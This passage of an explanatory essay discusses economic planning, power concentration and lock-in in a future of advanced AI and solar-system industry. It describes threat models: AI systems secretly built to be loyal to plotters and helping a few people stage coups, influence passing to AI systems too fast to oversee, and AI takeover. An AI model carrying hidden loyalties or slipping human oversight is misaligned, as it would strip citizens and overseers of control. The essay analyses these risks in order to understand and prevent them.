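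Planners also need a measure of cost. Cottrell and Cockshott defend labour time, with adjustments for consumer demand. That measure would fail in a fully automated economy, because every product would have a labour cost of zero. Energy is the obvious replacement around a star. Shalizi notes that Kantorovich's proof linking the planner's prices to labour works equally well for any other input, such as electricity. But the choice of unit would affect which resources planners used. If they measured cost only in energy, a tonne of rock from Mercury might cost the same as a tonne from an asteroid, even though mining enough of Mercury would destroy the planet.

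People also disagree about how much the future should count when planning long projects. Economists often discount later benefits by a fixed percentage a year. Cottrell and Cockshott complain that this made almost free tidal power from a proposed barrage across the River Severn look nearly worthless, because much of it would arrive decades later. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for about a seven-trillionth of the same benefit today, so no project that pays off on the scale of a star's life could be justified. Without any discount, however, the benefits to vast future populations could outweigh almost any sacrifice by the living. Present wants cannot settle the disagreement either, because big investments change what people want, just as the television industry, Lange pointed out, created the demand for television sets.

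### Remaking nature by plan

In 1948, after a drought and famine, the Soviet government announced the Great Plan for the Transformation of Nature. It called for more than 5 million hectares of new trees, an area larger than Denmark, to shelter farmland on the southern steppe from dry winds. Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who dominated Soviet biology, told planters to put oaks in dense clusters. He believed that plants of the same species do not compete and that the weaker ones die for the good of the group. Many of the saplings died, and the government dropped the plan after Stalin's death in 1953. Foresters who knew better had little chance of being heard, because the state backed Lysenko.

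The Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, suffered far more lasting damage. In 1960 it was the world's fourth-largest lake, and Soviet planners were diverting more water from the two rivers that fed it to irrigate cotton and other crops. The geographer Philip Micklin found that by the mid-2000s the lake had lost 74 per cent of its area and 90 per cent of its water. The water left in its southern parts had become more than ten times as salty, the native fish had largely disappeared, and winds carried salt and dust from the dry bed. A dam has since revived a small northern part. The lake kept shrinking after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 because the new states depended on the same canals.

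Micklin reports that some Soviet experts had expected the Aral Sea to shrink and accepted this because they considered a cubic metre of water more valuable in a cotton field than in the lake. They gave too little weight to the lake and the people who lived from it. A better computer using the same weights would probably not have saved it.

The political scientist James C. Scott offered a general explanation of such disasters in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). States simplify what they govern so that officials can measure and control it. That is often harmless, and Scott thought it led to catastrophe only when combined with a strong faith in scientific planning, a government willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. Like Hayek, he stressed practical local knowledge that official records leave out. His account fits the Aral Sea well, because fishing communities on its shores had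 no power to stop the canals.

Market economies have also destroyed ecosystems without any central plan. Commercial hunters in North America helped reduce the passenger pigeon from billions of birds to none by 1914. Farmers chasing high wheat prices ploughed up the southern Great Plains, and drought turned the soil to dust in the 1930s. Defenders of markets can answer that nobody owned the pigeons, so nobody had a reason to keep them alive. But the farmers often owned their land, and Cottrell and Cockshott point out that an owner can profit by using up a resource while it is cheap. Scott himself warned that large-scale capitalism simplifies the world as states do. These examples weaken the case against planning in particular, but they do not reduce the danger of single, very large projects, such as taking Mercury apart, that would be very hard to reverse if they proved to be mistakes.

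### Planning before full automation

Like Benanav, the socialists Neel and Chavez (2023) think a society need not wait for full automation. In *Forest and Factory*, they argue that no firm technical barrier prevents the present world from running on communist lines, but that it lacks a political movement able to begin the change. They scorn Bastani's slogan, "fully automated luxury communism", and complain that utopian writers use full automation and direct democracy as magic to avoid explaining how anything would get made.

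Their own example is a factory that makes small electric motors. Machines insert the magnets, but final assembly takes a lot of tedious manual work, which companies now send to places where labour is cheap. In their communist society, groups of enthusiasts compete to automate this work, and the winners gain only prestige. The remaining manual work might become a ceremony, like a harvest, for which people travel to the factory at certain times of year.

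The example is concrete, and it would let people settle questions of ownership before the machines arrive. It also depends on enough people volunteering. Neel and Chavez recognise that contests for prestige might become a new form of domination. They expect specialist associations to watch for this, but an association that could stop others from dominating would need considerable power of its own.

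### Who enforces the plan?

Mises noted in 1920 that a community can direct what it owns only through "a special body". He treated the make-up of that body as a side issue because he thought no such body could calculate properly. If computers remove much of that difficulty, its make-up becomes the main issue. Fernández Salguero observes that being able to compute a plan does not determine who controls the system.

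If a civilisation votes to use a tenth of its star's power for new habitats, the operators of some collectors might refuse to send their share. To enforce the plan, the planning body must be able to cut off those operators' supplies or take over their machines, and it could use the same powers against critics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe a similar imbalance inside companies, where a local manager can withhold only one site but headquarters can shut that manager out of the whole network. They warn that centralising economic decisions in this way can also centralise political power.

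A civilisation could divide the planning among many partly independent bodies. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can manage shared resources this way, with local monitoring and agreed ways of settling disputes. Some division would be unavoidable between stars, where messages take years. But unless one body can overrule the others, nobody can guarantee that they will all follow the plan. A body that can do so holds the decisive power, whatever the law says about ownership.

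## Why might control over abundance pass to a few?

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the British writer C. S. Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others. His first examples were the aeroplane, the radio and contraception. Buying a ticket does not give a passenger the power to fly, because those who own, make or license the aircraft can refuse to carry her. Other people can also use aircraft to bomb her, or radio to feed her propaganda.

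Lewis thought public ownership would only change who held this power. Without a world state, he argued, one nation would hold it over others. Even in a world state, majorities would in principle hold it over minorities, and in practice the government would hold it over the people.

He then considered how each generation shapes the world its successors inherit, and limits its predecessors' power by rebelling against tradition. He imagined one generation learning to give its descendants whatever character it liked, through selective breeding and scientific education. The descendants might own wonderful machines, but they would use them as that earlier generation had decided. It would dominate all later generations, and a small minority within it would make the choices.

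Lewis called this minority the Conditioners. Earlier teachers had passed on a morality that they also had to obey, which he called the Tao. The Conditioners would instead choose which morality to instil, so they could not use morality to guide that choice. They would have only their own impulses, which come from things like heredity and digestion. Nature would then rule the Conditioners and, through them, everyone else.

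The first step is too sweeping, because technology gives some people power over others mainly when they can cut off the supply. Vaccination had wiped out smallpox by 1980, and no owner or official can now charge for the benefit. But a family that receives its power from a distant swarm depends on the operators every day, and would be much harder to cut off if it had solar panels on its roof.

The argument about generations depends on a technique for shaping minds that works far better than any so far. Lewis himself noted that educational planners from Plato to Locke had achieved little because mothers, nurses and children were stubborn. But a generation can bind its successors without shaping their minds. If it takes Mercury apart, for example, later generations cannot choose to keep the planet.

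The last step of Lewis's argument is the weakest, because a mother who learns that evolution gave her a love for her child does not usually love the child less. Lewis would answer that she no longer has a reason to prefer that impulse to a cruel one. The political point holds either way, because even kind Conditioners would leave everyone else dependent on their kindness. Lewis assumed that such a group would exist and said little about how it would come to power.

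### Rulers who need nobody

Control could pass to a few if rulers stop needing the people they rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and soldiers. A state that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse an order.

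AI could weaken all these forms of dependence at once. Machines would do the work, the profits from that work would supply the tax revenue, and automated surveillance and weapons would replace much of the police and army. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the results would have less to lose. Kulveit and colleagues add that the lost influence might pass to AI systems rather than to a few people. These systems might work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee.

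The nearest existing case is what political scientists call a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who aren't taxed have less reason to demand a say in government. The idea that such wealth harms a country's politics is part of the "resource curse". The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic.

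The evidence is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period, in some cases back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when many governments took over the foreign companies that had kept much of the profit. If they are right, the danger comes from money that goes straight to the rulers, as it could under public ownership of a Dyson swarm.

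Some democracies have survived great resource wealth. Norway was a long-established democracy when drillers found a huge oil field in 1969, and it remained one. Botswana discovered diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost an election and left office peacefully. These cases show that the resource curse is avoidable, but neither government stopped needing its people. Most Norwegians kept working outside the oil industry and paying high taxes. No state has tested whether democracy can last when citizens contribute almost nothing that the government needs.

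People might also fight back before they lose their leverage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback that worsens the problem and treats people as passive. He cites the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 for limits on AI. He also expects outcomes to differ by place, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers very differently.

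This is a good criticism of any forecast in which the whole world slides smoothly into powerlessness, but it is less reassuring about where the slide might end. The screenwriters could win concessions because the studios still needed their scripts, while the Luddites lost to a government with plenty of soldiers. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when employers and governments still need the people who are resisting.

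### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also come to dominate the others simply by growing faster. Ordinary growth does not have this effect. If two economies start at sizes A and B and both grow at the rate g, the first one's share after t years is

Ae^(gt) / (Ae^(gt) + Be^(gt)) = A / (A + B).

The growth cancels out, so a country that starts with 60 per cent of the total keeps 60 per cent.

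Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains why AGI might change this. An economy could spend its output on more machine workers, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. In the essay's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that

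Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting size and k is a constant. Output shoots upwards as kY₀t approaches 1, and the bigger economy gets there first. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and grows at 3 per cent a year, while its rivals have 40 units and grow at 2 per cent.

| Years | Leader's output | Rivals' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
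| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The rivals' output has nearly tripled, yet the leader has made them economically irrelevant without a war. The formula cannot hold forever, because it soon gives an infinite economy. Forethought also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. When countries trade freely, the growth of each depends on the size of the whole bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded with each other and left it out, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States' share to about 70 per cent, if it rose as steeply as Britain's did during the industrial revolution. The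 United States and its allies already have more than half.

Members of a bloc might hesitate to outgrow everyone else for fear that their partners would later outgrow them. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Forethought answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

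The most serious objection is that others can copy the leader's technology. AI companies would earn a great deal by selling their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German firm might use an American system to learn how to build advanced robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

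In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a critic argues that other countries would copy the leader's technology too slowly for it to matter. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, human engineers abroad would take months to understand a product that was already obsolete. The essay's author replies that those engineers would have good AI too, so copying would also speed up. Much of their disagreement is about timing. A six-month lead might be decisive if machines could take over most of the world's production within a few months, but if that took many years, the followers would have time to obtain equally good AI and catch up.

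They also disagree about how much bargaining power other firms would keep. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead, and governments could tax any factory on their soil. The critic expects a superintelligent competitor to get around such obstacles, for example by luring away ASML's suppliers and staff.

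A single company would find it harder still. Forethought calculates that a firm with $1 trillion of machines that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. The essay's original estimate for the period soon after AGI was a doubling time of about a year, which would leave the firm with less than $2 trillion after nine months. According to a later note, faster doubling is more plausible once AI is well beyond human level.

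### The race for the Sun

An economic lead on Earth might be temporary, because a leader that ran out of new technology would stop growing and others could catch up. Forethought argues that resources in space could make the lead permanent. If a country with 90 per cent of the world's output claimed 90 per cent of the sunlight, it would keep that energy even after other countries had learned to make the same machines.

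Someone could win lasting control at three stages. The first is on Earth, where a power could win by having the best AI or the fastest self-replicating machines. If nobody wins there, one power might take most of the Sun's energy by being the first to complete a swarm of solar collectors. If several powers end up sharing the Sun, the contest moves to other stars, where one power would find it much harder to reach everything before the others.

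At the second stage, a head start gives a builder a larger share of the Sun's output. Suppose two builders double their collectors every year and one begins five years early. The early builder always has 32 times as many, so when their collectors capture all the sunlight, the late builder has only about 3 per cent of it. The late builder might get even less, because a leader with just a thousandth of the Sun's output would have about 19 billion times as much power as humanity now uses, and could try to block its rival's launches. The leader could also put its collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade everyone else's. The rival could respond by moving its own closer still, but only until the heat ruined its equipment.

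The five-year head start is the weakest assumption. Machines that can build a swarm can also build factories on Earth, so any power that had them would already be racing to expand. If the head start were only one year, the second builder would still end up with a third of the Sun's light. Secrecy would not protect the lead for long, because mining and manufacturing on that scale would be hard to hide. The leader would also have to send power or weapons across interplanetary distances, and a rival with far better AI might defeat a swarm's owner from Earth. These objections suggest that the first stage would be more decisive than the second.

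### Power with few helpers

A small group could also seize power outright. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove one of the main obstacles, the plotters' need for other people's cooperation. When Soviet hardliners tried to take control in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems in their place would refuse such an order only if someone had designed them to.

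AI could help a few people seize power in several ways. Leaders might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others trust. A few officials might keep the most capable systems to themselves. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* names the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that such coups could happen in established democracies.

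Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the best ones with several parties. They also want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. This would help even when an inspector misses something, since one disloyal system would face others that its makers did not control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies similar reasoning to hardware, and proposes spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. Sharing also adds risk, because each extra party with a powerful system might misuse it.

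Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, so the argument relies on how much earlier plotters depended on their helpers. The same technology could also protect a constitution, because a robot army designed to refuse illegal orders might be more reliable than a human one, as long as no single person could change its instructions.

### Who controls the air

People who defy their rulers on Earth still have air to breathe, but in a settlement on Mars someone has to manufacture it. Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008) that this will make space unusually favourable to tyranny. The surroundings are so lethal that settlers will need far more safety rules than people do even in polar regions. They will also depend on one another for survival, which gives anyone who runs a vital system a means of control.

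Distance would make the problem worse. *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny*, also by Cockell, says that the scale of space will encourage isolation and self-sufficiency. An isolated settlement has few outsiders to witness abuses or take in refugees. Cockell told Page 99 Test (2022) that some central power is inevitable because anarchy would quickly lead to disaster, so he does not think settlers could solve the problem by doing without government.

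Iain M. Banks expected the opposite, arguing that people with self-sufficient ships can leave rulers they dislike. This is compatible with Cockell's fear, because settlers would have that freedom if they owned their ships and air supply, but not if they rented both from their employer.

*Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* (Cockell, 2009) calls for institutions that encourage competition and break up monopolies, above all in oxygen production. Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space* shows a tongue-in-cheek poster Cockell made that urges settlers to grow plants for oxygen so they don't have to rely on a central facility. Small, separate oxygen units would serve the same purpose, as would public information about how much oxygen the settlement has.

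Storing oxygen might also help. A person uses roughly 0.8 kilograms a day, so a month's reserve weighs about 25 kilograms. A family with its own tanks could hold out long enough to bargain. But it would also need water, warmth and working carbon dioxide filters, and the authorities could object to thousands of private oxygen tanks for honest safety reasons.

Cockell warned in 2008 that space settlers might need so many laws and political mechanisms to protect freedom that the protections would themselves become a form of despotism. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, is more confident that well-designed institutions could reduce the danger. No permanent space settlement exists to test either view. Submarine crews and Antarctic researchers put up with strict discipline, but they go home after a few months to countries whose courts can punish a brutal commander.

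### A new East India company?

For now, the people who run rocket companies have the most control over access to space. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, calculate that SpaceX's share of all the mass launched into orbit rose from under 10 per cent in 2014 to nearly 80 per cent in 2025. Its share within the United States was 94 per cent, and China's main state-owned space company had 93 per cent of the Chinese market.

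Competition in space launch did not spread as prices fell. Launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $87,000 in 1960, $15,000 in the early 2000s and less than $4,000 by 2025. Much of the recent fall came from reusable rockets, which repay their development costs only if they fly often. SpaceX created its own demand by launching thousands of Starlink communications satellites, which accounted for 72 per cent of its launches in 2025. Launching more often gave the company experience and lowered its costs, and rivals without their own satellite networks struggled to keep up.

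Marcuzzi and Terzi compare this with the trading companies that European states sent to Asia from the seventeenth century. The English East India Company's charter of 1600 allowed it to make treaties, govern territory and wage war. The company lent the state money and bribed members of Parliament. At one point, nearly a quarter of members owned its shares. By the 1770s, leading figures thought its collapse would ruin the empire. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India only in 1813, and the government took over the company's territories in 1858, after famine and financial crisis.

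The American government already depends on SpaceX for military communications and for carrying astronauts. In 2025 President Donald Trump threatened to cancel the company's contracts, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the capsule that takes American crews to the International Space Station. Musk backed down within hours, but until then one man's threat had put the country's access to the station in doubt.

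The comparison has limits, since SpaceX has no army and no charter to govern anyone. Marcuzzi and Terzi accept that space has no peoples to conquer or tax, but think companies could gain power there in much the same way. In *Engineering Territory*, Utrata is more suspicious of the difference and argues that picturing space as an empty frontier relies on the same logic colonisers used to justify taking inhabited land.

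Dominant countries and companies can also lose their position. Portuguese ships led the sea trade with Asia in the sixteenth century, before the Dutch and then the English overtook them. SpaceX was a minor launcher in 2014. Its American competitor Blue Origin first recovered the booster of an orbital rocket in November 2025, almost ten years after SpaceX did. Such catching up is encouraging at today's pace of growth, but in an economy that doubled every year, a ten-year lead would mean a thousandfold advantage.

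Marcuzzi and Terzi doubt that the US government will restrain SpaceX while the country is racing China, so they look for ways to make the government less dependent on the company without weakening it. The government could attach conditions to its contracts, pay to keep a second launch provider in business, appoint a board member or buy a minority stake. Allied countries could also pool their orders to support an alternative. These measures would be cheapest now, while SpaceX still needs public customers.

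### Rival powers

Rivalry between great powers may be the strongest protection against a single ruler. If one country began to outgrow the rest or claim most of the Sun, the others would have strong reason to stop it while they still could. They might form a trading bloc, copy its technology or threaten war. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis, which makes outgrowing the world look easier than it would be. A country facing permanent irrelevance might take risks it would never take in an ordinary trade dispute, especially if it had nuclear weapons.

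The same rivalry weakens the checks on power inside each country. Marcuzzi and Terzi observe that it discourages governments from restraining their own dominant companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to push states into automating their armies and administrations, because states that keep relying on people may fall behind. Even without a single ruler, the world could then end up with two or three powers, each run by a small group that no longer needs its own citizens. Those groups might find it easier to divide the solar system than to fight over it.

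## What is lock-in?

If two or three powers divided the solar system between them, the arrangement might collapse within a decade or last as long as the Sun. The second outcome would be lock-in, a term from economics, where the best-known example is the typewriter keyboard layout.

### Why keyboards start with QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (Paul David, 1985) uses the keyboard to explain path dependence, in which events far in the past, including accidents, strongly influence later outcomes. The Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes spent years rearranging the keys of his typewriter because its metal bars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. Its mechanics finished the layout and put all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in one row so that salesmen could type the name quickly.

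At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Inventors soon built typewriters that did not jam, and one rival layout had a main row of ten letters that could spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David traces this to touch typing, which teachers developed in the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted the layout that most typists knew, so each new user made QWERTY more attractive to the next. Retraining a typist was expensive and moving the keys on a new machine was cheap, so the makers of rival typewriters adopted QWERTY.

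### How chance can pick a winner

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) modelled this kind of story mathematically in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published a well-known version of the model in 1989. In the model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone gains from choosing what others have chosen.

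Suppose a customer's preference matters as much as two and a half extra users. Someone who prefers B will still choose it when A is two users ahead, but will choose A when it is three ahead. From then on everybody chooses A, so its lead can only grow. The same applies if B gets three ahead first.

| A's lead | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 100% |

On average, one side wins after only nine customers. The first customer alone moves the odds from even to two to one, simply by arriving first. More generally, if A's supporters switch once B leads by L users, and B's supporters switch once A leads by U, the chance that A wins is

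L / (L + U).

If A's supporters held out until B was six ahead, while B's still gave in once A was three ahead, A would win two-thirds of the time. Stronger support improves A's odds, but B could still win the market by luck.

In Arthur's model, a technology becomes locked in only when each choice makes the next one like it more attractive. He contrasts this with hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the best dam sites run out. When both technologies in the model become less attractive as more people adopt them, they eventually share the market equally, whatever order the customers arrive in. When both become more attractive with adoption, the leader's advantage keeps growing, so a small subsidy to the loser soon has no effect.

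### Was QWERTY a mistake?

David called QWERTY "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which reportedly showed that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard would pay for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. The ergonomic studies it cited gave Dvorak an advantage of roughly 2 to 6 per cent, far below the 20 to 40 per cent that Apple had advertised. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient answers to the problems of their time.

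Liebowitz and Margolis also questioned the theory. In one of Arthur's examples, the first user gains 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and is better for everyone once more than thirty people use it. If customers look only at their immediate gain, they all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that anyone who owned B and knew these figures could pay the early users to join and recover the money later. They accept that history shapes outcomes, and that people make choices they later regret because they lacked information. But they doubt that markets often stay stuck with a mistake that people recognise and could profitably correct. They give the example of home video, where Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, yet VHS overtook it within months because VHS tapes could record for longer.

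This is a convincing reply to the claim that QWERTY was a costly error, but lock-in does not require an error. In Arthur's simplest case, drivers on an island must settle on one side of the road, and either side would do. The reply is also less reassuring outside markets. An entrepreneur can sell a better video recorder. But a dissident cannot buy out a dictatorship, and people not yet born cannot pay anyone to leave Mercury intact.

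### Lock-in as falling uncertainty

*AGI and Lock-in* applies the idea to whole civilisations. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a particular time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less so afterwards. In the keyboard example, the uncertainty disappears when one side gets three users ahead.

The definition needs to specify whose uncertainty it means, because an ignorant person may be unsure about something that is already settled. *AGI and Lock-in* uses the uncertainty of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. This observer knows far more than we do, but still treats things like the weather and the genes of future people as random.

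Global value lock-in is a narrower case. Before it happens, powerful people, institutions or AI systems might adopt many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others. Value lock-in can be permanent, lasting until the civilisation ends, but the term also covers cases that last millions of years and make a large difference to how good the future is.

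Lock-in can include situations that people are able to change but never will. A ruler who could abolish his dictatorship tomorrow, but has altered his own mind so that he never will, is not trapped in any ordinary sense. Yet his subjects would see little difference between his rule and one that nobody could end. Defining lock-in as a state that nobody can escape might seem simpler, but it would leave out this case. Toby Ord took roughly that approach in *The Precipice*, where he wrote of key aspects of a civilisation becoming "almost impossible to change".

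The probability-based definition handles this case, but *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges a drawback. The definition treats a government that rashly imposes its first idea the same as a society that has thought carefully for centuries and remains open to argument, but is unlikely to change its mind.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he prefers the term "persistent path dependence". It describes an effect that could easily have failed to happen, should last for a meaningful fraction of the civilisation's life, and predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. He prefers it partly because lock-in has no sharp boundary, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable". According to a note in the *Better Futures* series, which includes the essay, he also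 found that the word "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion while he was drafting. He worries that the word leads people to underestimate what they can still influence.

The keyboard example supports MacAskill. Someone who looked only for the moment of lock-in would notice the customer who put A three ahead but miss the first customer, who had already moved the odds to two to one. "Lock-in" is still a convenient word for extreme cases, where MacAskill accepts it as a simplification.

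### What could become locked in?

Lock-in could fix very different things, and each kind would leave other things free to change. In the table, the examples of extinction and dispersal come from *AGI and Lock-in*, and the examples of Stalin and the star systems come from MacAskill. The example of designed descendants resembles Lewis's Conditioners.

| What becomes fixed | Example | What could still change |
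|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out | Another species might build a civilisation |
| Rule by one group | Stalin copies his mind into machines and fills the police and army with the copies | Laws, borders and economic policy |
| Values | One generation designs all its descendants to share its moral beliefs | Rulers, institutions and technology |
| Division of resources | The first owners of each star system can defend it cheaply for ever | Government and culture within each system |
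| Loss of coordination | Independent groups send settlers in different directions until no common authority is possible | Nearly everything within each settlement |

Different kinds of lock-in can occur separately. Dispersal through space might permanently rule out a world dictatorship, but each group of settlers could still set up a small one. A fixed set of values could last through many changes of government.

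A society can therefore keep changing and still be locked in. Railways are an example. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, points out that the distance between the rails outlasts any equipment built to fit it. New lines copy the spacing of the lines they join, even when their engineers would prefer another. Similarly, a civilisation might hold fiercely contested elections for a million years without any party ever being able to question who owns the stars. MacAskill's examples include a society that can never leave a cycle of boom and bust. He also considers a future in which either the United States or China comes to dominate the world with the help of superintelligence. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still affect how good the far future is.

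Lock-in can also preserve things most people would want to keep, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could end civilisation. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might be built to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Some such protection may even be necessary to stop a worse system from taking over permanently, although whether anyone should attempt it is a separate question.

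### Do the effects of our actions fade?

Many people doubt that anything we do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, could predictably matter in a million years. On this view, the effects of our actions "wash out", meaning that after some date they make no or almost no predictable difference to how good things are. Suppose a new constitution has a 1 per cent chance each century of losing all its influence in some upheaval. It then has a 37 per cent chance of still mattering after 10,000 years, but only about one chance in 23,000 after 100,000 years. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) examines a closely related worry, that effects on the far future may be nearly impossible to predict.

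A thought experiment in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shows why this matters. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent worse at every later time. If a good future is worth 100 points, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. But if the harm faded after a few centuries, accepting the government would clearly be better, because extinction would be permanent.

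MacAskill first replies that extinction is less of a special case than it seems. He thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who occupies our region of space, and it would be good for the far future only if the likely replacements were not much better than human civilisation. A similar comparison applies to preventing an AI takeover, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks these efforts matter in the long run therefore already accepts that who is in charge makes a lasting difference. MacAskill's probabilities are guesses, but the argument requires only a reasonable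 chance that another civilisation would replace ours.

His second reply is that constant change in the past does not guarantee that it will continue. He compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. The ball settles because it loses energy, so the comparison works only if the causes of historical change will also weaken. MacAskill thinks they will, because new technology could remove or reduce several of them, including the deaths of rulers, the independent minds of each new generation and competition from outsiders.

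The arithmetic behind the objection also applies to entering lock-in. If a civilisation has a 1 per cent chance each century of entering a permanent state, it has a 63 per cent chance of being in one after 10,000 years. *AGI and Lock-in* gives this as a solid reason to expect some features of society to stabilise eventually. The argument depends on permanent states being possible, which is the main point in dispute, and it does not show that lock-in will happen soon.

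Rulers might not need to secure permanent power at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can keep itself in power for ten years and uses that time to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such steps would last more than 10,000 years. However, if each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all ten would be only 35 per cent, so each step would have to be safer as well as longer than the one before.

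MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control from humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, its variance would fall by a third if the odds shifted to about 79 to 21 in favor of either outcome. In the keyboard example, those odds fall between the odds for a lead of one user and those for a lead of two. The average reduction would be the same if there were a one-in-three chance that everything is settled by 2100 and a two-in-three chance that nothing is.

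MacAskill presents the estimate as his own judgement and does not derive it from data or a model. He cites forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus, which gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045, but these concern when the technology will arrive, not what people will do with it. The figure also depends on how one measures value. For someone who thinks the best futures are a million times better than ordinary ones, nearly all the variance in the future's value comes from whether those futures happen, so settling everything else this century would hardly reduce it.

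## Could a regime or its values last for millions of years?

MacAskill's estimate assumes that something settled this century could stay settled. This assumption has little historical support, since most states have lasted a few centuries and even the longest-lived empires only about 2,000 years. The usual explanation for how a regime could last for millions of years is that AI could do the jobs that rulers have always had to give to people, who die and think for themselves.

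### How long states have lasted

A hazard rate is the chance per year that something still in existence will end. In people it doubles about every six or seven years, so few live past 100, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found that the hazard rate for premodern states rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then stayed roughly level.

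Luke Kemp, a co-author, gives more detail in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team listed 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and found the same pattern in 291 political units from a separate database. The pattern held when they excluded dynasties, which often end because of succession disputes. Growing inequality, conflict within the elite and environmental damage could all make old states more fragile, but the team has yet to establish which of these matter.

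Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, reached a different conclusion using data on 168 empires. They lasted 298 years on average, and their risk of falling in any given year did not seem to depend on their age. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, found the same pattern among agrarian civilisations.

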